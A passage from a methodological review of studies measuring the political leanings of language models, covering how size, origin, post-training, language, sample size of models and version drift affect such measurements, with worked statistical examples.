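Exler and colleagues conclude that a model's political lean depends on its size, its release date and the language of the question, but not on its country of origin. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, find ideological differences between models from different regions and between models from different companies in the same country. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace a model's preference for some countries over others to the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

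| | Exler and colleagues | Buyl and colleagues | Bladon and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, all open-weight, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 19, open-weight and closed, 7 to 405 billion parameters | Seven base models and their assistant versions, 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Subject | Policies in a German election | 3,991 political figures | Disputes between two countries |
| Task | Answer yes, neutral or no | Describe a person, then rate how favourable the description is | Choose which country acted more justifiably |
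| Languages | German, English | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Spanish | English, French, Chinese |
| Evidence on origin | One pair of models | Comparisons of four regions, and of companies in the US and China | Change between each base model and its assistant version |

#### Size

The best evidence that a model's size affects its political leaning comes from the Llama models, which share a developer. Exler and colleagues turned each model's agreement with five parties into a left–right score, where 0 is the centre and 100 percent is complete alignment with the party furthest left. Calculated from their published agreement figures and averaged over the two languages, the score for Llama 2 rises from about 11 percent at 7 billion parameters to about 19 percent at 70 billion. For Llama 3, it rises from about 13 percent at 8 billion to about 24 percent at 70 billion. Llama 3 also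 leans further left than Llama 2 at both sizes.

The study's broader comparison by model size is less convincing. The small models average 9 percent, the medium ones 14 and the large ones 22, but Mistral 7B, which gave mostly neutral answers and scored about 4, lowers the small-model average. Without it, the small models average about 12, close to the medium ones. Only two models are medium-sized, and both large ones are Llamas, so the study cannot show that size has the same effect in other families.

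Some models in other studies do not fit this pattern. *Measurement Validity* reports self-expression scores for the three Qwen2.5 models that fall from 2.72 at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.81 at 3 billion, then rise to 3.38 at 7 billion. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Teuken, a German model with only 7 billion parameters, was among the most progressive models when asked in French or Spanish. Its developers had designed it to reflect European values, which suggests that deliberate design choices can matter more than size.

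#### Region and company

Buyl and colleagues asked each model to describe a politician, activist or other public figure, without asking for its opinion or hinting that the study was about politics. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They had labelled the figures with 61 tags for political positions, such as support for environmentalism or for the free market, so they could calculate which positions each model's descriptions favoured.

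Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Jais and Silma, the two models made for Arabic speakers, were at the opposite, conservative end. American models writing in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison varies both the language and the developer, but language also had an effect on its own, since the same model gave different assessments in different languages.

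Models from the same country also differed significantly. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive social causes, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models asked in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia. Findings from one American or Chinese model are therefore a poor guide to other models from the same country.

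The company pattern does not hold consistently across tests. Buyl and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, but in Timoneda's audit, xAI's Grok differed widely from both companies' models on abortion. However, in the older study Grok 1.5 described thousands of public figures, while in the newer one Grok 4.3 answered a question about abortion law.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and the models they compared differ in size as well as region. The Arabic-oriented models have 9 and 30 billion parameters, while most of the Western ones are several times larger. If size affects values, as Exler and colleagues believe, it could explain part of the gap between regions.

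#### Later training

Bladon and Bent came closer to isolating a cause by comparing each base model with the assistant made from it. They wrote 79 short stories about conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and made versions of each with different country names and with the roles reversed. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 stories where the preferred answer usually switched with the question, as it should.

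The scores are log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of siding with China divided by the probability of siding with its opponent. Zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model and +2.91 as an assistant. The assistant's score corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Training mainly on Chinese text therefore did not by itself give the base model a measurable preference for China.

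In six of the seven families, later training moved the model toward the side associated with its developer. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved toward it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. If each family were equally likely to move either way, the chance of at least six matches would be

$$\frac{7 + 1}{2^7} = 0.0625,$$

because there are seven ways to get exactly six matches and one way to get all seven. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 0.125, which is too high to rule out luck by the usual standard of 0.05. A test that also takes the size of each shift into account gives 0.032.

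The results varied between models. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, while the other three Chinese assistants ended up close to neutral or slightly against it. Mistral's results are hard to interpret because its base model gave almost no probability to either answer. Its assistant version, made in France, sided with France when asked in French but against it when asked in English, so "the developer's side" is at best a rough description. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its final choices split almost evenly, although the underlying probabilities still slightly favoured China.

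Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might have preferences that a multiple-choice test fails to reveal. They also cannot tell whether developers intended the shifts or caused them by accident while training for something else, such as helpfulness.

#### Do the results conflict?

Most of the findings are compatible. A Chinese model could support rent limits in Germany as strongly as an American one and still side with China in a dispute over airspace. The German questionnaire barely covers international disputes, and the conflict stories don't cover domestic policy. Bladon and Bent tested models within a narrow range of sizes, so their study neither supports nor contradicts an effect of size.

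The studies conflict over the general claim that a model's origin does not matter, and Exler and colleagues' evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against it. Their one comparison used two further-trained versions of the same Qwen model, so it shows at most that two different rounds of later training led to similar answers about German politics.

The three studies come closest to agreeing on language, though its effect differs between models. Exler and colleagues found that most of their models leaned further left in English than in German, but DeepSeek R1 and Mistral leaned further left in German. In Bladon and Bent's study, five of the seven assistants became more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, and the other two became less favourable. A researcher who finds that language affects one model can expect it to affect another, but not necessarily in the same direction.

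Open and closed models may also differ in their views. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models were more culturally progressive than open-weight ones, averaging 4.54 against 2.58 on one of their questionnaires. They report a p-value below $10^{-25}$, which is only possible if they counted repeated runs as separate observations. Counting each model once would still leave a noticeable gap, but it would be much less certain. The gap also has several possible explanations, since closed models come from different companies, are often larger, and may have had different safety training.

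Researchers could separate these explanations by testing small and large models from several developers in each country, including base versions where available. They would need to ask the same models about both domestic policy and international disputes. Much of this is already possible with open-weight families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but the largest closed models have no public base versions, so researchers could only guess at how later training affected them.

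## How many models does a general claim need?

The number of models a researcher has to test depends on the claim, because models differ in how far they lean and in whether they answer at all. Testing six named chatbots is enough to draw a conclusion about those six. If the conclusion is about language models in general, those six have to represent all the others, and the margin of error has to allow for the models that nobody tested.

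### Fixed and random models

Statisticians call a factor *fixed* when the conclusions cover only the cases in the study, and *random* when those cases represent a wider population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which examines claims about GPT-4, explains the difference with a thought experiment from Coleman (1964) that Clark made well known in 1973. An experimenter wants to know whether people spell nouns better than verbs, tests one list of each, and finds a difference. A second experimenter using other lists may get a different result. Both want to draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, but they have treated the words as a fixed factor when they should have treated them as random. A researcher who tests three chatbots and draws conclusions about "LLMs" makes the same mistake by treating the models as a fixed factor.

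*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) states that a generalisation covers only the random factors. In its example, a researcher ranks three language models by how well they solve chess problems. The positions are random, so the ranking may hold for new positions, but testing more positions will not support a conclusion about a fourth model. The paper defines external validity as the probability that two independent repeats of a study, of the same size, give similar results. For a claim about language models in general, a repeat would require drawing a new set of models.

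Modelling language models as random effects does not make them a random sample. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) entered seven open-weight models as random effects in a study of performance across languages. Their calculation treats all seven as independent draws, but six of them come from three developers (Qwen, Cohere and Sarvam), two from each.

### Six models on a left–right scale

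Suppose a researcher tests six models on a scale where negative scores are left-wing. The models' average scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each model answered the questionnaire 100 times, and its scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. The same data give three different 95 percent intervals, depending on what the researcher wants to estimate.

| Question | Treatment of models | Interval |
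|---|---|---|
| What is the average of these six models? | Fixed | −3.1 to −2.9 |
| What is the average of all models in the population? | Random | −4.6 to −1.4 |
| Where will one new model from that population score? | Random | −7.2 to 1.2 |

The second and third intervals come from

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation between models, $n$ the number of models, and $t$ a multiplier that is 2.57 for six models. Both formulas assume a random sample and scores that roughly follow a bell curve. The researcher can say with some confidence that the average model is left of centre, but a seventh model could easily turn out to be slightly right of it.

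More runs per model would barely change this. The variance between the six measured scores is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, of which run-to-run noise contributes only $1^2/100 = 0.01$. The other 2.24 comes from real differences between models and would remain even with a million runs per model. More runs would noticeably narrow only the first interval.

Adding models helps some claims more than others. In the table below, only the number of models changes, while the average and standard deviation stay the same. The last column is for a yes-or-no trait that every tested model shows.

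| Models tested | Interval for the population average | Interval for one new model | Share of the population that could still lack the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4.6 to −1.4 | −7.2 to 1.2 | 39% |
| 12 | −4.0 to −2.0 | −6.4 to 0.4 | 22% |
| 24 | −3.6 to −2.4 | −6.2 to 0.2 | 12% |
| 60 | −3.4 to −2.6 | −6.0 to 0.0 | 5% |

The interval for a new model hardly narrows after the first dozen models, because models differ from one another and a larger panel only measures that difference more precisely. The last column follows from probability. If a share $q$ of the population lacks the trait, the chance that six randomly drawn models all show it is $(1-q)^6$. When $q$ is 39 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so finding the trait in all six models cannot rule out, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that 39 percent of the population lacks it.

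The same calculation limits what can be concluded from the broadest political panel. Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 models, and none scored on the economic right. Even if they had drawn those models at random, up to 11 percent of the population of models could still score there.

### More runs, more prompts or more models

Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for working out which part of a measurement most needs repeating. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models in a tutorial for linguists. In his example, three models grade 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the same grading instructions and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 grades. He generated all the data artificially, so his figures illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real model.

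The method first divides the variation in the grades by source. To apply it to opinions, one can replace the learners' requests with political statements and the grades with how strongly a model agrees.

| Source of variation | Share in Kishore's example | Equivalent in an opinion study |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 67.5% | Models in general agree with some statements more than others |
| Requests × models | 9.5% | Models differ over which statements they favour |
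| Runs and unexplained error | 6.7% | The same model answers differently when asked again |
| Models | 4.8% | Some models agree more with everything |
| Requests × prompts × models | 4.5% | Rewording changes particular answers in particular models |
| Prompts | 3.3% | Some wordings raise agreement with everything |
| Requests × prompts | 3.2% | Rewording changes which statements models favour |
| Prompts × models | 0.5% | A wording raises agreement more in some models |

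The first row is the signal. The generalizability coefficient is the signal as a share of the signal plus the error that would change the order of the requests:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_q n_m n_r}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source. The letters $p$, $q$ and $m$ stand for requests, prompts and models, and $e$ for run-to-run variation and unexplained error. $n_q$, $n_m$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of prompts, models and runs. A coefficient of 1 would mean that another researcher, using other acceptable prompts and models, would rank the requests in the same order. A second measure, the dependability coefficient, also counts differences that shift all the scores up or down. It suits a claim that models are left of centre, because that claim depends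 on the level of the scores as well as their order.

Kishore then puts different numbers of prompts, models and runs into the formulas to project what each design would achieve.

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
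| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

One call to each of three models gives a better result than five calls to one model. No number of further calls to that one model would match that result, because the number of runs, $n_r$, appears only in the last term of the formula. Unlimited runs of one model with one prompt remove that term but leave the rest. With Kishore's variances, the generalizability coefficient can then rise no higher than about 0.80.

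A researcher who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have missed all of this. Each combination of prompt and model scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on that check, which most authors would report as excellent.

A researcher interested only in these three models can treat them as fixed. Their disagreements about particular requests then count as signal, and the coefficient for four prompts, three models and one run rises from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore accepts 0.98 only for the narrower claim about what this panel judges.

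The projections' reliability depends on how accurately the variances are estimated. With three models, Kishore's 95 percent interval for the variance between models runs from 0.020 to 4.136. He suggests either reporting such intervals or treating the models as fixed and limiting the claim to the models tested.

Estimates from real data can be just as imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used the method to ask whether five models would keep their relative positions on safety if the tests or the software set-up around each model changed. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the positions might be almost meaningless or quite reliable. About 59 percent of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one test and badly on another. Even with twice as many set-ups and three times as many tests, the projected coefficient was only 0.51. The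 study measured safety, but a ranking of models from left to right based on a single questionnaire could also change with a different questionnaire.

A researcher also has to estimate each source of variance separately before using the method to choose between them. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, gives a similar formula for deciding whether an audit needs more runs or more models. But the variances it reports come from a simpler analysis that combines model and prompt into one source, so a researcher cannot use them to decide whether the next call should go to a new model or a new prompt.

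### Why related models count for less

All these calculations assume that each model is an independent draw. Suppose instead that a panel has twelve models, four from each of three families, and that scores within a family have a correlation of 0.6. In other words, 60 percent of the variance between models lies between families. The effective number of models is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{12}{1 + 3 \times 0.6} \approx 4.3,$$

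where $k$ is the number of models per family and $\rho$ the correlation. The twelve models carry less information about the population average than six unrelated ones would. Testing more siblings soon stops helping, since three families could never be worth more than $3/0.6 = 5$ independent models, however many members each had.

Several groups have measured how alike models are, mostly by looking at shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which by the same formula makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

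The effective number of models depends on what the researcher measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kind of task. The panel was worth about two votes when they counted only right and wrong answers. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators when they measured how closely its answers matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied the models' departures from the human answers were.

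These figures do not translate directly into the number of models an opinion study needs. When models vote on a right answer, shared mistakes make their agreement less convincing. But an opinion study aims to describe the models themselves, so similarity across the whole population reduces the number it needs to test. If every model gave the same answers, testing one would be enough. Generalising becomes a problem when the tested models resemble each other more than they resemble the untested ones.

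*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring that difference. It covers 349 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with the 13 percent expected from random guessing. Other things being equal, a shared developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. Most of the similarity was therefore common to models in general.

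Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across developers, so a panel of leading models may look more uniform than the population that includes small ones. The developer's name is also an imperfect guide to how similar two models are. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

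Correlations between errors can also exaggerate how alike models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models forecast the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge.

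#### Similar answers to open questions

Opinion research also uses open-ended requests, which have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and described 25 of the models in detail. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

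Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between replies to different requests, which share no topic. In the re-analysis, replies to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

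A real effect remains, since pairs of replies in the original study passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the original replies by content, 90 percent of those from 43 open-weight models used the river. Neither research team had a usable sample of human answers, so people might favour the river just as much.

None of these studies measured political opinions, so the correlation of 0.6 in the example is an assumption. Researchers who test several models per family could estimate the correlation from their own scores, but with three families the estimate would be very rough.

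### A study that tried both treatments

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, ran their analysis twice, treating models first as fixed effects and then as random effects. They tested whether six models could distinguish words they had produced from words the user had supplied, and did not study opinions. In one experiment, each model received the whole task either in a single message or in four successive turns.

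The main results held under both treatments. Splitting the task into turns made models less likely to miscopy the user's word, with an estimated effect of −1.80 (in log-odds) in each case. Differences between models accounted for 36 percent of the variance in copying errors, 49 percent in the accuracy of judging a word's source, and 4 percent in ratings of how related two words were. Ranjan and colleagues warn that six models are too few to estimate these shares precisely, and they advise readers to treat the results as specific to the models tested.

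That caution is justified, and treating the models as random was also less demanding than it sounds. The analysis let each model have its own error rate but assumed that splitting the task changed every model's errors by the same amount. Errors actually fell in five models and rose in the sixth, from 0 to 14.6 percent. If splitting the task had no consistent effect, five or more of six models would move in the same direction about 22 percent of the time. This simple count ignores the size of the changes, but it shows that the tiny reported p-value comes mainly from the 1,728 trials rather than the six models. The six models also come from only two families, with four versions of Gemma 3 and two Llamas.

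In an opinion study, taking the same shortcut would mean allowing models to differ in how far left they lean but assuming that, for example, asking in Arabic shifts every model by the same amount. A stricter analysis would also allow the effect to vary by model, but estimating that variation requires more models.

### Is there a population to sample from?

Some would reject treating models as random at all, because there is no complete list of models to sample from. Testing more models does not solve this. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models, all reached through one gateway, but still describes them as "an availability sample" in its limitations section. A sample of today's models also cannot include future ones, which may behave differently from their predecessors, as GPT-5.5 seems to in its readiness to take political sides.

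The objection is right that the intervals in the worked example have no strict justification for a convenience sample. But treating models as fixed does not solve the problem if the author still makes claims about "LLMs" in general. The random interval at least estimates how uncertain the result would be if untested models varied about as much as the tested ones. The true uncertainty is probably larger when the tested models are well-known products that resemble each other.

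One way to avoid the problem is to define a small population and test all of it, such as the main chatbot of every company above a stated number of users. The set of models is then fixed, so uncertainty about the average comes only from prompts and runs. Testing most of the population also helps. If the six models in the worked example were a random draw from only eight products, a standard correction would halve the width of the interval for the average, to between −3.8 and −2.2. Defining a small population is the best option when the question is about the products people use now, but the findings would not cover small open-weight models or next year's releases.

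Researchers who want to make a broader claim can choose models that differ as much as possible in size, country, developer and training. If a trait appears in all of them, it is less likely to depend on any one of those features. Li and colleagues give some evidence that variety is worth pursuing for its own sake. They started with panels of five or seven models chosen for accuracy and replaced at most two models in each, which raised their measure of variety by 25 to 56 percent and slightly improved accuracy. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A deliberately varied panel still can't show what percentage of the model population has a trait, and its average depends on how many unusual models the researcher included.

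A theory of which models resemble each other would make such choices less arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), which concerns models' internal workings, calls for a "phylogeny", or family tree, for predicting which pairs of models will share a mechanism. With an equivalent for opinions, researchers could test one model from each branch. They might also be able to make cautious predictions about a new model's opinions from its training, which they cannot do with random sampling.

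Weighting models by use changes the population being studied from models to conversations. A population of conversations at least exists, and a company could sample it at random. The result would then describe what the public reads, and an unpopular model with unusual opinions would barely affect it.

The last option is to make only claims that one counterexample can settle. Grok 4.3's answers on abortion are enough to refute the claim that every model takes the liberal side whenever it takes one. One model is enough for this, and here more runs of it are useful because they show that the answer was not a fluke. But refuting a claim about all models doesn't show whether the exceptions are one in three or one in a thousand. Testing also can't establish that no model could ever show some trait, because it can never cover every possible model. Milička thinks that such claims need an argument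 from how models work, not a larger panel.

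## Can results from different years be compared?

Researchers have given the Political Compass Test to OpenAI's models since early 2023, and several groups report that newer versions score further right than older ones. A difference like this may reflect a real change in the models, but it can also come from a different prompt, scoring method or selection of models. To interpret it, readers first need to know which systems the researchers compared.

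### One snapshot, one name or one company

The simplest comparison is between results from the same model snapshot on two dates. The snapshot's parameters are fixed, so a researcher who asks it the same questions in March and September should get the same range of answers. Any difference comes from chance, the software that runs the model, or changes in the researcher's prompts and scoring.

Results from different years can differ by chance alone. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that their behaviour had changed. It also checked how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the two rates reported in that check as 2.8 and 7.0 percent.

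Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, sent more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The models' replies varied irregularly from day to day, even at temperature zero and without internet access.

Other studies track a model name over time, though the provider may change which snapshot that name refers to. On 2 October 2024, GPT-4o's replies changed abruptly because OpenAI had switched the name from the May snapshot to the August one. Such a difference shows that the service has changed, but not that either snapshot has.

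Cen and colleagues could not explain every abrupt change. On 3 September, the replies of several Claude and GPT models changed, while those of Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote before and after that date, but afterwards it typically began with an apology. The researchers measured how far each reply was from the model's average reply, so their method detects new phrasing as well as new opinions. The cause could also be the researchers' own software, since models from two rival companies changed on the same day.

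Chatbot websites can change with even less warning. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used the public chat interfaces of five chatbot configurations. Twice a day, he asked each to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. He found three changes in the services:

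- Mistral moved his account to a new interface on 27 September, which he noticed mainly because an option had a new name. The average strength of the chatbot's scores, ignoring their sign, fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its stated confidence fell from about 4 to 3 out of 5.
- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days it said August 2026. On those days it wrote longer comments and rated a set of proposed reforms as less contested.
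- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in mid-September. At its highest effort setting, 14 percent of its scores were zero, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before 22 September. Anthropic had documented no change.

Vasilyev chose the five Opus days after looking at the data, which exaggerates the contrast. But nearly all the differences remained significant when he compared every day before 22 September with every day from that date on. A researcher who tested Opus 5 only on those five days would have described a more neutral model than the one people used for the rest of the month.

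The widest comparison is between successive products of one company, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. Any difference in their results combines the effects of everything the company changed, including the model's size, training data and policy on political questions. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 because he had saved conversations from February 2026, before he began his main study in July. The two releases differed in which users got an answer and in the content of the answers. He notes that his data show that Grok changed, but not why.

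The result also depends on which products a study includes. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures whether models treat politically opposed requests alike, in tone and in helpfulness. OpenAI's models did not improve steadily:

| Model | Average consistency |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% |
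| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% |

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 would show a large improvement, while comparing it with GPT-5.2 would show almost none. Grok's scores also rose and then fell, from 54.4 percent for Grok 3 to 67.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 48.4 percent for Grok 4.3. The test measures even-handedness, so it does not show whether any of these models moved left or right.

### Three reports of a shift to the right

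The best-known study is *"Turning right"?* (2025), in which Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu gave the Political Compass Test to several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025), they collected 3,000 responses from each model. They used three accounts in case the answers depended on the user, left the randomness setting at its default, and prevented earlier answers from influencing later ones. All the versions scored as libertarian-left, but the newer ones were further right.

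ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* gives 3,000 as the total for all the models, not the number for each. It lists GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 as an earlier version and GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106 as newer ones, so at least part of the study compares an earlier and a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo. It describes the rightward shift as statistically significant but "not extreme".

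Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds* that Liu and colleagues suggested new training data, interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot as possible causes of the shift. Conversations with users cannot alter a dated snapshot, although a company may train its next model on them. Liu and colleagues' study cannot separate these causes, because all three could differ between one snapshot and the next.

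Aksoy and colleagues extended the comparison to four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), requesting each by a dated identifier. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning, though they still showed some bias and gave answers typical of a progressive personality.

The figure of 4,000 probably counts completed questionnaires. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gave each model both a political test and a personality test 100 times in each of five roles. The same design with four models gives 4,000 questionnaires. Only 400 of them would show the models' political scores when the models were not playing a role.

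*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tracked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right. The drift was larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with a new release. A shift that begins with a release and lasts for weeks is less likely to be chance than a difference between two test dates.

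The models also hedged more over time, which may explain part of the drift. If a left-leaning answer gains enough qualifications to count as neutral, its score moves right even though the model has not adopted a right-wing position.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found no significant change in response to Washington politics, except in Grok. Such a test could easily miss a small drift, so the result does not contradict *Changing Tunes*.

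### Is the shift larger than the noise?

A researcher can judge the size of a shift by comparing it with the effect of rewording the question. Röttger and colleagues introduced the Political Compass statements in ten ways that meant the same thing, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Each axis runs from −10 to +10, with negative scores for left-wing economics and libertarian social views. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when they asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when they told it to "state" its opinion. The distance between these positions is

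$$\sqrt{(3.2-1.5)^2 + (4.4-1.9)^2} \approx 3.0.$$

This was one of the newer snapshots in Liu and colleagues' study, so the result is directly relevant to the shift they reported.

Weber and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same scale. With no assigned role, GPT-3.5 averaged (−6.59, −6.07) and GPT-4 averaged (−5.40, −4.73), a distance of about 1.8. The snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, are dated only 13 days apart, so the difference is between two products and is weak evidence of change over time.

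The table compares this difference with the effects of changing how the test is given. The last two rows come from *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which measured the two axes separately.

| What changed | Size of the change in compass points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 1.8 |
| Wording, in GPT-3.5 | 3.0 |
| Wording, in Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2.9 |
| Language, in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | Often 0.5 to 0.8 on one axis |
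| Reasoning switched on, in Qwen 3 | 0.33 to the left on the economic axis |

Rewording the prompt can therefore shift a model's results more than replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 did. But the comparison is a little unfair, because 3.0 is the largest distance between the results from any two of ten wordings, and most pairs would be closer.

A rough calculation corrects for this. If ten scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest is on average about 3.1 standard deviations. A gap of 1.7 on the economic axis then suggests that scores vary across wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.55. If two identical models each got a randomly chosen wording, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of $0.55\sqrt{2} \approx 0.78$. The economic difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 1.19, about 1.5 times as large, and wording alone would produce a difference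 of at least that size about 13 percent of the time.

Weber and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the same difference. This shows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer this particular prompt differently, while the rough calculation was meant to estimate whether researchers who had used two other wordings would have found the same thing.

Giving both versions the same wording should reduce the noise if the wording affects them in the same way. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, a change of wording moved two models in opposite directions. Mistral's economic score was −3.6 when the prompt asked for its "perspective" on the statements, and −6.0, further left, when the prompt asked how it "perceives" them. For GPT-3.5, "perceives" gave the less left-wing of the two published scores. Successive versions of one model may react more similarly than models from two companies, but a researcher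 would have to test this.

Vasilyev measured noise, change over time and differences between chatbots on a single scale from −5 to +5. The table shows the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action.

| Two scores from | Average difference |
|---|---|
| The same chatbot on the same day, with an identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| The same chatbot 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62, or about 1.0 for Mistral |
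| Different chatbots on the same day | 0.67 to 0.88, or 0.38 for two settings of Claude Opus 5 |

Most of the difference in scores after 25 days had appeared after one day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, probably because the actions were listed in a new order each day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. A researcher who ran the test once in September and once in October could easily mistake day-to-day variation for drift over the month.

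### What else differs between versions

A model can move towards the centre of the Political Compass without changing sides on any statement, because the test gives more weight to "strongly disagree" than to "disagree". Across all of Weber and colleagues' political tests, including those with assigned roles, GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option 31 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 3 percent. Both models agreed with about 37 percent of the statements, though not necessarily the same ones, so part of the apparent move to the centre probably comes from less emphatic answers.

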